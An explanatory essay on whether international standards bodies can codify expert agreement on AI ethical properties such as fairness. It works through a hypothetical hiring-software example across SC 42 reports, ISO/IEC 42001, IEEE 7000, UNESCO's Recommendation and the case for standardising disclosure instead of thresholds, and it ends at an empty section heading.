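# Can expert consensus on the ethical properties of AI systems be standardised internationally?

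## What it means to standardise an ethical property of an AI system

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to name, make, test or manage something, so that strangers can rely on the same description of it. Standards bodies, which write these agreements, began with subjects such as screw threads and electrical units. Since 2017 they have also worked on artificial intelligence, including the ethical properties of AI systems. These are features, such as fairness, transparency or openness to human oversight, that people consider morally important and want to be able to check. Standardising an ethical property internationally means getting experts from many countries to agree on it closely enough that a check in one country means the same as a check in another.

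Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications and shortlists the highest-scoring applicants for interview. Three employers, in Brazil, Germany and India, buy it, and each writes into the contract that the system must be fair. The vendor would like to test the product once and give all three the same certificate. Whether it can do so depends on what each employer means by "fair".

### From a principle to a threshold

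"Fair", as used in the contracts, is a principle. All three buyers can agree to it because it doesn't require the vendor to do anything specific. To turn it into a test that the product could fail, someone has to take four further steps, each of which involves a choice.

The principle first has to become a requirement that a vendor can meet or break. "The system must not put applicants at a disadvantage because of their group" would work once someone has decided which groups count. SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, has published an open-ended list in a report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023). The list includes sex, race, colour, religion, birth, disability and age. It does not name caste, though its entries "birth" and "social origin" might cover it. For an Indian employer, caste may be the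 first attribute to check. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), which describes a fairness-testing tool for India, lists caste first among the attributes through which bias can enter a model.

The next step is to choose an indicator, something observable that testers can take as a sign of fairness. They could look at who reaches the shortlist, who gets hired, or how often the system rejects people who would have done the job well. The last is arguably closest to what most people mean by unfair hiring, but it is also the hardest to observe, since the employer never sees the rejected applicants at work.

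The indicator then needs a measure, which is a rule for turning observations into a number. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the system shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women, the statistical parity difference is one rate minus the other, 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. The disparate impact ratio is one rate divided by the other. It is 1.25 if the men's rate is divided by the women's, as in the formula that Prakash and colleagues use, and 0.80 if the women's rate is divided by the men's. Settling which rate to divide by which is a useful and uncontroversial job for a standard. Other measures count only the applicants who are suitable for the job, and a system can show no gap on one of those while its statistical parity difference is still 0.06.

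The last element is the threshold, the value at which the system counts as acceptable. Nobody can determine by arithmetic alone whether 0.06 is small enough. A strict limit may oblige the vendor to change a ranking that it believes to be accurate, while a loose one may leave more women without an interview, and somebody has to decide which outcome to accept. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call this a "hard normative question", one that can be answered only by endorsing a particular reading of a contested concept or fixing an acceptable trade-off between competing interests. They doubt that a general standard could answer such a question even if its drafters wanted it to, because the right distribution depends on the application, the make-up of the groups and what is being distributed.

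### The four levels of a standard

A standard need not go all the way down this path. What it fixes can sit at any of four levels.

| Level | What the document fixes | For the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What words mean | "Bias" means a systematic difference in how the system treats groups of applicants |
| Procedure | What an organisation must do | The vendor records where its training data came from and tests for bias before each release |
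| Method of measurement | How to test a property | Testers compare the shares of men and women that the system shortlists, using a stated formula |
| Threshold | How much is enough | The two shares differ by no more than 0.05 |

(At 0.06, the system above would fail.) Countries can agree at one level and disagree at the next, so whether fairness "can be standardised" has up to four answers.

Plenty of vocabulary already exists. In the report that India adopted, SC 42 defines fairness as treatment, behaviour or outcomes that respect established facts, societal norms and beliefs and are not influenced by favouritism or unjust discrimination. A note adds that considerations of fairness "vary across cultures, generations, geographies and political opinions". Committees in Brazil, Germany and India could all agree to that definition because each would apply the norms of its own society. Laux and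 colleagues observe that an earlier SC 42 report, on bias, did not define fairness.

The main procedural document is ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It is a process standard, so it specifies what an organisation must do but not what its AI system must be like. For example, the screening vendor has to define and document its requirements for data quality, but it decides what quality is good enough. The scope of a European draft, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system", in the words of its abstract on StandICT.eu. Under that wording, the vendor and the employer have a large say in a more sensitive matter, namely which biases count as a problem.

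India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a telecoms standards organisation, published a fairness standard in 2023 that shows how a method of measurement can be standardised. A questionnaire is used to grade the risk of bias, the assessor chooses measures and thresholds, and tests then produce a single Fairness Score. As Prakash and colleagues apply it, the score summarises how far a system's results on several measures are from those of a baseline model that counts as fair. Two laboratories with the same data and the same baseline should therefore get the same score. However, the standard would be a poor fit for the screening software. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, note that it covers only tabular data and supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and job applications are largely free text.

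The documents give little detail on thresholds. Laux and colleagues examined SC 42's reports on trustworthiness, bias and ethics and found no firm normative thresholds, only what they call soft ones. One example is that a system which automates a human activity should do no worse than humans. In recruitment, this leaves open whether "worse" refers to speed, accuracy or consistency. The TEC standard has a step for thresholds, but the values are to vary by sector, so recruitment can differ from healthcare. Agarwal and Nene's own scheme leads from law through standards, assessment procedures and metrics to certification, with no separate layer for thresholds. That is an odd gap, since nobody can certify that a system is fair enough without a view on how fair it needs to be.

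### Two meanings of consensus

People who say that experts have reached consensus on an ethical property may mean either of two quite different things.

Researchers use "consensus" to mean a statistical result. They typically get it from a Delphi study, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. The researchers set a threshold for consensus, such as 80% agreement. If 41 of 50 panellists agree that a hiring system should come with its shortlisting rates for men and women, agreement is 82% and the researchers declare consensus. With a threshold of 85%, the same answers would not count as consensus.

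The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the matter. The process must try to take every party's views into account, but consensus "need not imply unanimity". If opposition is sustained, the committee's leadership must hear the objectors and try in good faith to resolve the matter. It may proceed even if this fails. The leadership also judges whether consensus exists, and formal ballots with their own rules come afterwards.

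Agreement on a Delphi panel and consensus in a committee can differ. If the nine dissenters on the Delphi panel were the only members who spoke for job applicants, agreement would still be 82%, but a committee chair might have to treat the same nine as sustained opposition. A committee can also reach consensus when half its members are lukewarm, because silence does not count against a draft.

Neither kind of agreement shows that the experts are right. A Delphi percentage measures only one panel's opinion of the wording it was shown. A committee may reach consensus because the text has become vague enough for each member to read it differently, or because the people who would have objected never joined.

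Committees can also get things wrong. The drafters of ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility, wanted to include the precautionary principle (roughly, that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protective measures). States disagreed about what the principle required, and some governments worried that their experts' conduct in the drafting might help to create international law. According to Laux and colleagues, the drafters nearly recorded a consensus that did not exist, and only political intervention brought the text back to accepted principles. Lawyers could compare that draft with treaties and state practice, but there is no comparable record for checking a committee's view of how large a shortlisting gap is fair.

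### Who writes AI standards, and how they gain force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI together through ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and the Bureau of Indian Standards, which send experts and vote. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Luxembourg's standards body (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, with 18 standards published and 35 in development.

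Two other international bodies matter here. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, issued a standard in 2021 that sets out testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and it has a fairness standard in preparation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is drafting a recommendation on the quality of conversational AI that lists India's Fairness Score as a metric. Agarwal and Nene report this as a sign of progress. (Agarwal, an official in India's telecommunications department, helped to devise the score.)

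A buyer can tell from the type of an ISO/IEC document whether it can contain requirements. An International Standard can, and so can a Technical Specification, which committees use for subjects still under development. Two competing Technical Specifications may coexist as long as neither conflicts with an International Standard. A Technical Report is for information only and cannot contain requirements or recommendations. SC 42's documents on trustworthiness, bias and ethical concerns, which Laux and colleagues searched for thresholds, are all Technical Reports, so they contain nothing the screening vendor must comply with.

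Standards are voluntary, but several things can make one hard to refuse, and the strongest is law. The EU's AI Act treats AI for recruitment as high-risk, so the German sale brings legal duties, and the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards that turn those duties into technical specifications. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can, but it judged that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard.

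Outside the EU, the pressure is more likely to come from buyers. India has no AI-specific law, according to Agarwal and Nene, but an Indian employer can still require conformity with the TEC standard in a tender, and a vendor that doesn't comply will lose the sale. A buyer can also ask for a certificate from an outside auditor, but should check what the auditor examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the vendor manages its AI work and gives the employer no information about the gap between 300 men and 240 women. Trade rules also encourage governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives these standards a special status, which makes regulations based on them easier to defend.

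### From ethics guidelines to standards tied to law

Most of this apparatus is recent. Between 2016 and 2020, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. The lists shared many headings, but SC 42, which began work in 2017, later remarked that the principles under those headings could contradict one another. The EU's 52-member expert group on AI spent nine months on its ethics guidelines but could not agree on "red lines", uses of AI that it would rule out, and the final text mentions only "critical concerns". The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 two months later. The Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001 was published that December. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament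 Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

There are three competing positions on how far this work can go. The most ambitious is that experts from different parts of the world can agree on a common set of ethical properties and on how to check them, so that the screening vendor could one day use a single certificate in São Paulo, Berlin and Delhi. Laux and colleagues defend a narrower programme, in which standards fix the tests, documentation and public reporting, and people with local decision-making authority set the thresholds. The third position is that expert consensus is the wrong way to settle ethical requirements, because legislatures, courts and the people affected should decide them.

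## The case that experts worldwide can agree on common properties

The bodies that write international standards hold the most ambitious of the three positions. On 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit on AI standards in South Korea. About 270 people from 49 countries took part, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026). The three bodies write that international standards, "reinforced through conformity assessment" (checks that a product meets a standard), build trust and help systems and regulators work together across borders. They promise to give more weight to social context and human rights, widen participation and train people. In ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standards work, called standards "technical tools to uphold the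 principles we want to live by", a view that treats the principles as already shared and only the tools as missing.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has gone further by offering states "a universal framework of values, principles and actions" in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021). All 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, according to a later UNESCO summary (2023). The Recommendation is voluntary and mostly concerns what governments should do, but two paragraphs are directly relevant to the screening vendor. In paragraph 56, UNESCO encourages states to consider certifying AI systems and recognising one another's certificates. In paragraph 64, it calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that assessors can judge systems objectively.

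The wording of paragraph 64 is almost identical to the stated purpose of IEEE's transparency standard. For each of several groups, such as users or accident investigators, that standard grades a system from 0 to 5 on how well the group can find out what the system is doing and why. Two laboratories should be able to agree that the screening software is at level 2 for users even if they disagree about whether level 2 is enough, and the buyer decides which level to require.

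Paragraph 64 does not include fairness. In the paragraphs on fairness, UNESCO asks developers and users of AI to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes, a requirement no laboratory can test. So even the text with the widest support contains no call for a measurable standard of fairness, the property that the three employers wrote into their contracts.

### The argument from convergence

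Hundreds of organisations have written ethical guidelines for AI, and their lists look alike. Jessica Fjeld, who led an early comparison at Harvard, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that she noticed the same vocabulary in each new document and wondered, "how similar was it really?" Several teams have since measured the overlap.

The best-known count of common principles is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. They searched web pages that collect AI ethics guidelines and ran Google searches for English phrases such as "AI principles". According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they kept documents that came from institutions, expressed a moral preference and were written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. That left 84 documents, which they coded by hand. They found eleven principles,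 five of which appeared in more than half the documents.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Ideas counted under it include |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | absence of bias, equality, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
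| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

The other six range from beneficence, or doing good (41 documents), to solidarity (6). No principle appears in all 84.

Later comparisons found much the same. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes, which it called a "normative core". According to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), Hagendorff found accountability, privacy or fairness in about 80% of guidelines and thought they might be the minimum requirements for an ethically sound system. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents and identified 17 recurring principles, with transparency again the most common. *Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) reported a "near consensus" on values and principles from a comparison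 that also included laws and international conventions.

The pattern has therefore held across different samples and coders. No one required telecoms companies and data protection authorities to choose the same headings, and Jobin and colleagues found about as many documents from private companies (19) as from government agencies (18). A standards committee proposing to work on transparency can reasonably assume that most of the world's guideline writers consider it important.

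The numbers overstate the agreement, though. The documents are not independent of one another. The G20's AI principles, for example, draw on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 84 documents include three reports by one American research institute and two versions of the same IEEE text. Of the 84, 34 come from issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom, three from Germany, one from India, and none from Brazil or China.

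The coding also groups different demands together. One document may call for unbiased training data and another for a right to appeal, and both count towards the 68 for justice and fairness. Under transparency, some authors want developers to disclose source code, others the system's limitations, and others who has invested in it. Jobin and colleagues themselves found "substantive divergences" in how authors interpret the principles, why they value them, whom and what they apply them to, and how they would implement them. Some proposed measures also conflict. Collecting more diverse data may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

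Convergence barely reaches the first of the four levels of a standard, because it identifies which terms need defining but doesn't define them. There is also little sign that the guidelines' writers wanted anyone to check compliance. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) tabulates some twenty guidelines, only four of which raise certification for AI products.

Martin and colleagues, who reported the near consensus, say that the shared principles are too abstract for developers to implement directly. They propose breaking values and principles down into indicators, which are phrased as questions with graded answers. They tried this on a robot that surveys radiological hazards and on a face-swapping program, and they think different systems are unlikely to end up with the same indicators. This is compatible with a belief in common properties, because Martin and colleagues are comparing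 different uses. A system that screens job applicants has the same use in Delhi as in Berlin, so one set of indicators for recruitment might serve both. But counting shared principles can't show whether the two countries would accept the same set.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The second argument is that experts can agree on common properties even though people's deeper values differ. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the theory that justifies the decision. Similarly, the three employers might all accept that the software must ignore an applicant's religion, one because the law requires it, another because discrimination wastes talent, and the third from a religious conviction that all people have equal worth.

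The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious and philosophical outlooks all endorse the same political principles, each for moral reasons of their own. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that holds only while neither side is strong enough to get a better deal. Committees revise standards every few years, so if a standard rests on a truce, a country whose market has grown may reopen its terms at the next revision.

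Two papers from 2020 brought these ideas to AI. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that people underestimate how much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. They wrote that countries can still cooperate where the disagreement is real, because they need not agree in every area and can sometimes settle practical questions while differing on abstract ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel argued that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than to identify the true moral theory. One route he considered is a global overlapping consensus, most likely on human rights.

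The negotiation of the UNESCO Recommendation is a fair test of this argument. Experts nominated by 102 member states took part in the formal meetings, and delegates spent more than 40 hours between those meetings on over 300 amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). One paragraph describes every human as belonging to "a greater whole". When the United Kingdom asked where this came from, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The paragraph stayed in the text but does not name Ubuntu. As the theory intends, a government can sign it for Christian or socialist reasons, or because it sounds harmless.

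The delegates also agreed on something more concrete, a list of grounds on which discrimination is wrong. The full meeting at first rejected a working group's version of the list, but later approved it. The list includes "descent" and "social origin", though not caste by name, and ends with "any other grounds".

Other compromises look more like avoidance. Delegates disagreed about whether AI systems are technological or "socio-technological", and resolved it by deleting the adjective. Iran and Russia wanted to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, and Russia also wanted to remove a reference to "local customs and religious traditions". Both references stayed, in a single sentence, and the rapporteur recorded that states saw this as a good compromise. They may well be right, but a company would learn little from that sentence about whether a local custom could justify a gap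 in its shortlisting rates.

Sunstein argues that people can agree on a particular result without sharing a theory, or on an abstraction, such as equality, without agreeing on what it requires in particular cases. A testable standard needs the first kind of agreement, but the comparisons of guidelines are mostly evidence of the second. The first two arguments for common properties therefore support each other less than they seem to.

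Still, this argument covers more than convergence does. A rule that the vendor must record where its training data came from is useful to people with many different motives, and so is a formula for comparing shortlisting rates. The argument therefore covers procedure and at least some methods of measurement. Thresholds are harder to agree on because people's motives, which had been set aside, matter again. The employer who worries about wasted talent may accept the gap of 0.06 if the ranking is accurate, while one who wants to make up for past exclusion may not. People do agree on numbers without a common theory, as they do with speed limits, but they usually get there by bargaining or voting, and the limits differ from country to country.

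### Precedent, and the cost of many rules

Standards bodies have worked on value-laden subjects before. ISO, for example, has guidance on social responsibility. The best precedent for a threshold is probably the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the web's standards body published in 2008 and ISO and IEC adopted in 2012. They are about equal access for disabled people, which is an ethical property on any definition. To meet the middle of their three levels, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. That figure comes from multiplying 3 to 1, an existing minimum for people with normal sight, by 1.5 to make up for a moderate loss of vision. Laws in the EU and the United States draw on the guidelines.

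This shows that an ethical standard can reach all four levels internationally. Agreeing on contrast was easier than agreeing on fairness in hiring for two reasons. First, research on eyesight could inform the required ratio, although choosing whose eyesight to design for was still a value judgement (the strictest requirement is 7 to 1, for people who see less well). Second, making text easier for one reader to see takes nothing from other readers, whereas if the screening system shortlists 60 more women to match the 300 men, either 60 men lose their places or the employer has to interview 60 more people. Transparency seems more like contrast in this second respect, at least until disclosure threatens privacy or trade secrets.

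Food standards are a weaker precedent. In 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body for food standards, set international limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The vote was 69 to 67, and the EU kept its ban. So an international body can set a threshold in a contested field, but this one was set without consensus and did not end the dispute.

The examples within AI are lower-level. Fu Lili (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, reports a Chinese standards official's claim that EU bodies have adopted a data-quality standard, whose drafting China led, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. The standard sets out a process for managing data quality, so it is a precedent for common procedures.

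One argument for agreement is that trade needs a common standard. If countries recognise one another's certificates in pairs, *n* countries need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. That is 3 for Brazil, Germany and India, and 1,176 for the 49 countries represented in Seoul. One common standard would replace them all. Small firms would gain most, since they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of each extra test. Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, similarly says that standards help "companies of all sizes" to reach global markets. On AI agents, for which ITU is now working on identity and trust, Onoe sees "broad agreement emerging on key principles". The standards bodies' shared database already lists more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. These do not yet amount to a common standard, because a vendor still has to work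 out which of them its buyers will accept.

Most of the vendor's saving would come from countries agreeing on a method of measurement, and agreeing on a limit as well would add less. Suppose three countries use the same method but set different limits for the gap in shortlisting rates: 0.10 in Brazil, 0.08 in India and 0.05 in Germany. One laboratory can measure the gap once for all three. If it is 0.06, the vendor can sell in Brazil and India straight away, and can either adjust the product for Germany or build everything to the German limit. But if Brazil compares all applicants while Germany compares only those suitable for the job, the vendor has to test twice, and closing one gap may widen the other.

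The cost of complying with many rules explains why firms want a single one, but it doesn't show that governments would agree to it. Some governments don't even see variety as a drawback. During the UNESCO negotiations, a phrase about "harmonizing AI-related legal norms" was removed after several governments objected that nobody had an international mandate to do this and that a variety of norms might leave room for improvement.

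### Whether the agreement is only verbal

Critics reply that states and companies have agreed on little more than wording. In *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), the news agency IPS pointed out that the members adopting the Recommendation included countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance it rejects.

That charge could mean that the signatories were insincere or that the text is too vague to bind them. Insincerity is the lesser problem for a standard, because others can still tell when a clear promise is broken. IPS could point to a breach because the Recommendation rules out using AI "for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Vagueness is more serious because the paragraph that contains the ban defines neither term, so a government can endorse it and deny that its own cameras amount to mass surveillance.

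UNESCO treats agreed wording as a first stage, to be followed by tools for applying it. Gabriela Ramos, then the responsible assistant director-general, wrote that a readiness assessment for states and an ethical impact assessment for AI projects would "ensure real change on the ground". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, told the Seoul summit that it was already putting the Statement into action. It cited its treaty on AI and HUDERIA, its method for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights (Council of Europe, *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, 2025).

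The negotiating record gives this answer some support, because governments don't usually object to phrases they consider empty. Singapore wanted to know who would receive the "code or datasets" that transparency might require companies to share. Russia and Iran were concerned about a clause on protecting whistle-blowers.

But the instruments UNESCO and the Council of Europe cite are assessment procedures, and none specifies an acceptable gap in shortlisting rates. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld and colleagues acknowledged "a wide and thorny gap" between stating such principles and achieving them, a passage Downes singled out in a commentary on the paper. Some of the resistance in the UNESCO talks was to checking itself. Russia wanted both assessments to be available only "upon request" and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Many states disagreed, but the paragraph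 that sets up the two assessments now offers them to "interested Member States".

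## The case for standardising procedures and disclosure instead of ethical thresholds

UNESCO and the Council of Europe stopped at assessment procedures, and Laux and colleagues think standards bodies should deliberately go little further. In their view, experts from Brazil, Germany and India can agree on which tests the screening vendor must run, what it must record and who may see the results. They would leave "local" decision-makers, from regulators and judges to the employer who buys the software, to decide whether a gap of 0.06 between men and women is tolerable.

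### Three pathways for a standards committee

Laux and colleagues discuss the AI Act as it stood before adoption. Some of the requirements that CEN and CENELEC had to specify, such as the control of bias, can't be applied without a value judgement. A committee specifying such a requirement has three options, which Laux and colleagues call pathways.

A standards committee can make the ethical judgement itself, for instance by writing a limit of 0.05 into the standard. To do so legitimately, it would have to consult a wide range of groups, deliberate openly and reach a result that serves everyone affected. Laux and colleagues doubt that it could, because industry has great influence in standards bodies and the public has very little. EU law also defines standards as voluntary technical or quality specifications, so a committee has no mandate to decide what is lawful.

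The second pathway is to find existing agreement, mainly in laws and treaties, and copy it into the standard. Laux and colleagues call this consensus tracking and find that ISO has preferred it in the past. The third pathway, which they recommend, is to prescribe disclosure and let others set the ethical threshold.

Advocates of this approach rely mainly on the precedent of ISO 26000, the guidance on social responsibility. ISO's consumer policy committee, which mainly reflected industry's interests, wanted a management system standard that firms could be certified against. A second advisory group included labour, environmental and consumer organisations, UN bodies and developing countries. It recommended guidance only, arguing that ISO "does not have the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations". It also urged ISO to avoid issues that can only be resolved politically, and to give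 more weight to intergovernmental agreements than to private codes. ISO largely followed this advice. ISO 26000 contains no requirements, and ISO regards any offer to certify a firm against it as a misrepresentation.

The precedent supports only half of the middle view, because the second group didn't want ISO to set social obligations but didn't want a certifiable procedure either. Laux and colleagues point out that the EU could not repeat that outcome, because the AI Act depends on standards that can be used to assess conformity.

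SC 42 shows a similar reluctance in its reports on AI. India adopted one of them, ISO/IEC TR 24028, unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The opening clause excludes "levels of trustworthiness" from the report's scope. SC 42 later explains that views of what makes a system trustworthy depend on people's values, and that the relevance of Buddhism, Ubuntu or Shinto to AI is still relatively unexplored. Laux and colleagues found no red lines in the report. SC 42 mentions the privacy principle of collecting no more data than necessary, then says that machine learning makes this difficult, so a vendor could cite whichever statement suited it.

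SC 42 says that its report on ethical and societal concerns (ISO/IEC TR 24368, also adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards) is not intended to "advocate for any specific set of values". Laux and colleagues think the report still assumes more agreement than exists. In it, SC 42 cites literature suggesting that some human values are potentially universal, a claim that Laux and colleagues call a "rather elusive statement". SC 42 also describes human rights as moral principles, although many are legal rights that courts enforce. Its examples are all civil and political rights, so they omit the right to work, which is relevant to hiring software.

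Technical reports cannot contain requirements, so the lack of thresholds in these two is weak evidence of what SC 42 would do in a full standard. Laux and colleagues worry more that if a harmonised standard does not specify the acceptable gap, the vendor can choose its own limit and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. If the shortlists later prove discriminatory, the recruiter who used them may be blamed despite having had little say in the design.

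### ISO/IEC 42001: managing risk by the organisation's own criteria

ISO/IEC 42001 is a better test of SC 42's intentions because it does contain requirements. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). A vendor that follows it first identifies the parties with an interest in its AI, such as employers, applicants and regulators, and decides which of their requirements its management system will address. Top management issues an AI policy. The vendor then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable and compares each risk with them. It also assesses how the software could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse.

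To treat the risks, the vendor selects controls and compares them with the 38 listed in an annex. These include a process for recording where data came from and a channel through which outsiders can report harm. The vendor need not use all 38, but it has to justify its choices in a "statement of applicability". Designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. The vendor then carries out monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action.

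The guidance on monitoring shows who chooses the numbers. SC 42's example is the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable) with recall (the share of suitable applicants who reach the shortlist):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 405 of the 540 people on the shortlist are suitable, and there were 675 suitable people among all 2,000 applicants, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. The organisation decides whether F1 is the right measure and what value the system should reach. (F1 does not depend on how many of the 540 are women, so the vendor needs another measure for fairness.)

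Suppose the vendor sets its limit for the gap in shortlisting rates at 0.10, measures 0.06 and records both. An auditor can conclude that the vendor has a criterion and applied it. If a competitor has a limit of 0.05, finds the same gap and releases its system without acting on it, the auditor should report a nonconformity. The firm with the stricter limit can therefore fail an audit that the laxer firm passes. The auditor has some grounds to challenge the limit itself, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and a limit that ignored discrimination law would be hard to reconcile with that. But the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to show that 0.10 is too high.

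Under the general terms of TÜV Rheinland (2026), a certification company, auditors look beyond the paperwork to verify that a management system is effective, and the client must show that it applies its own procedures and must correct any nonconformity. ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so auditors again judge the vendor against its own plans. A buyer should also ask whether there was an outside audit, because organisations may adopt the standard purely for internal use, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on: AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

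A firm can follow a standardised procedure in full and still sell a system that treats women or lower-caste applicants badly. Defenders of procedural standards can reply that thresholds don't rule this out either, since a system that meets the threshold for women may still disadvantage a caste that nobody tested for. They can also argue that the procedure requires the vendor to put its criterion in writing and makes managers answerable for the remaining risk, which creates evidence for a later dispute.

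That second reply depends on outsiders' access to the evidence. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor can share the results of its impact assessment, where appropriate, with "relevant interested parties as defined by the organization". Applicants might be able to report unfairness but not see the figures that would support a complaint.

### IEEE 7000: from stakeholders' values to system requirements

IEEE 7000 covers the design of a particular system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of an organisation. IEEE published IEEE 7000 in 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it a year later. Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the standard's working group, and Winkler, who was a member, describe the method in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022).

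The design team first studies where and how people will use the system. It then works through three questions with a broad group of stakeholders, each drawn from a moral theory:

- Which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if many people used it? (utilitarianism)
- How would it affect people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the values at stake do the participants consider so important that society should preserve them? (duty ethics)

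If the culture in which the system will operate has a different ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition.

The team identifies core values in the answers, along with the more specific qualities that support or undermine each one, and uses law and philosophy to fill gaps. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. The seven criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking.

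Applicants assessed by the screening software might say they want to know why they were rejected. The team could record dignity as the core value and giving reasons as one of its qualities. From these it writes an "ethical value requirement", for example that every rejected applicant receives the main reasons in plain language within five days. It then identifies what could prevent this, perhaps a model whose decisions cannot be explained, and adds a control against it. A "Value Register" links each control to the value it serves through a numbered chain.

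An auditor can follow that chain and test the product against the requirement, so a buyer learns more about the product than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend testable thresholds and expect certifiers to use them, but these are "set out by the innovation team". A team that promised reasons within two months could conform just as well. An auditor also cannot infer from conformity that the system is lawful or safe. IEEE states in the notices printed with the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 7000* (2022), that complying with it does not amount to compliance with regulations or guarantee safety. According to its official abstract, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy.

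According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), the working group wanted products to be compatible with the values of the communities that use them, so what counts as "ethical" can vary by community. Three employers could follow the same method and end up with three different sets of requirements. This is an advantage under the middle view, but it is risky when the stakeholders' answers happen to suit the seller.

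Two groups of students at WU Vienna reached different conclusions about a system for tracking customers inside a fashion shop for older people. One group had read a list of ethical principles and named privacy as the main issue. The other had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, and it named helpfulness. It found that these customers cared less about privacy if they got quick service in return. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning against starting from lists, though the visit may explain the difference as well as the list does. A retailer would presumably prefer the second group's answer. As a safeguard, law, human rights and existing guidelines can move privacy back up at the ranking stage.

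### What certification changes in practice

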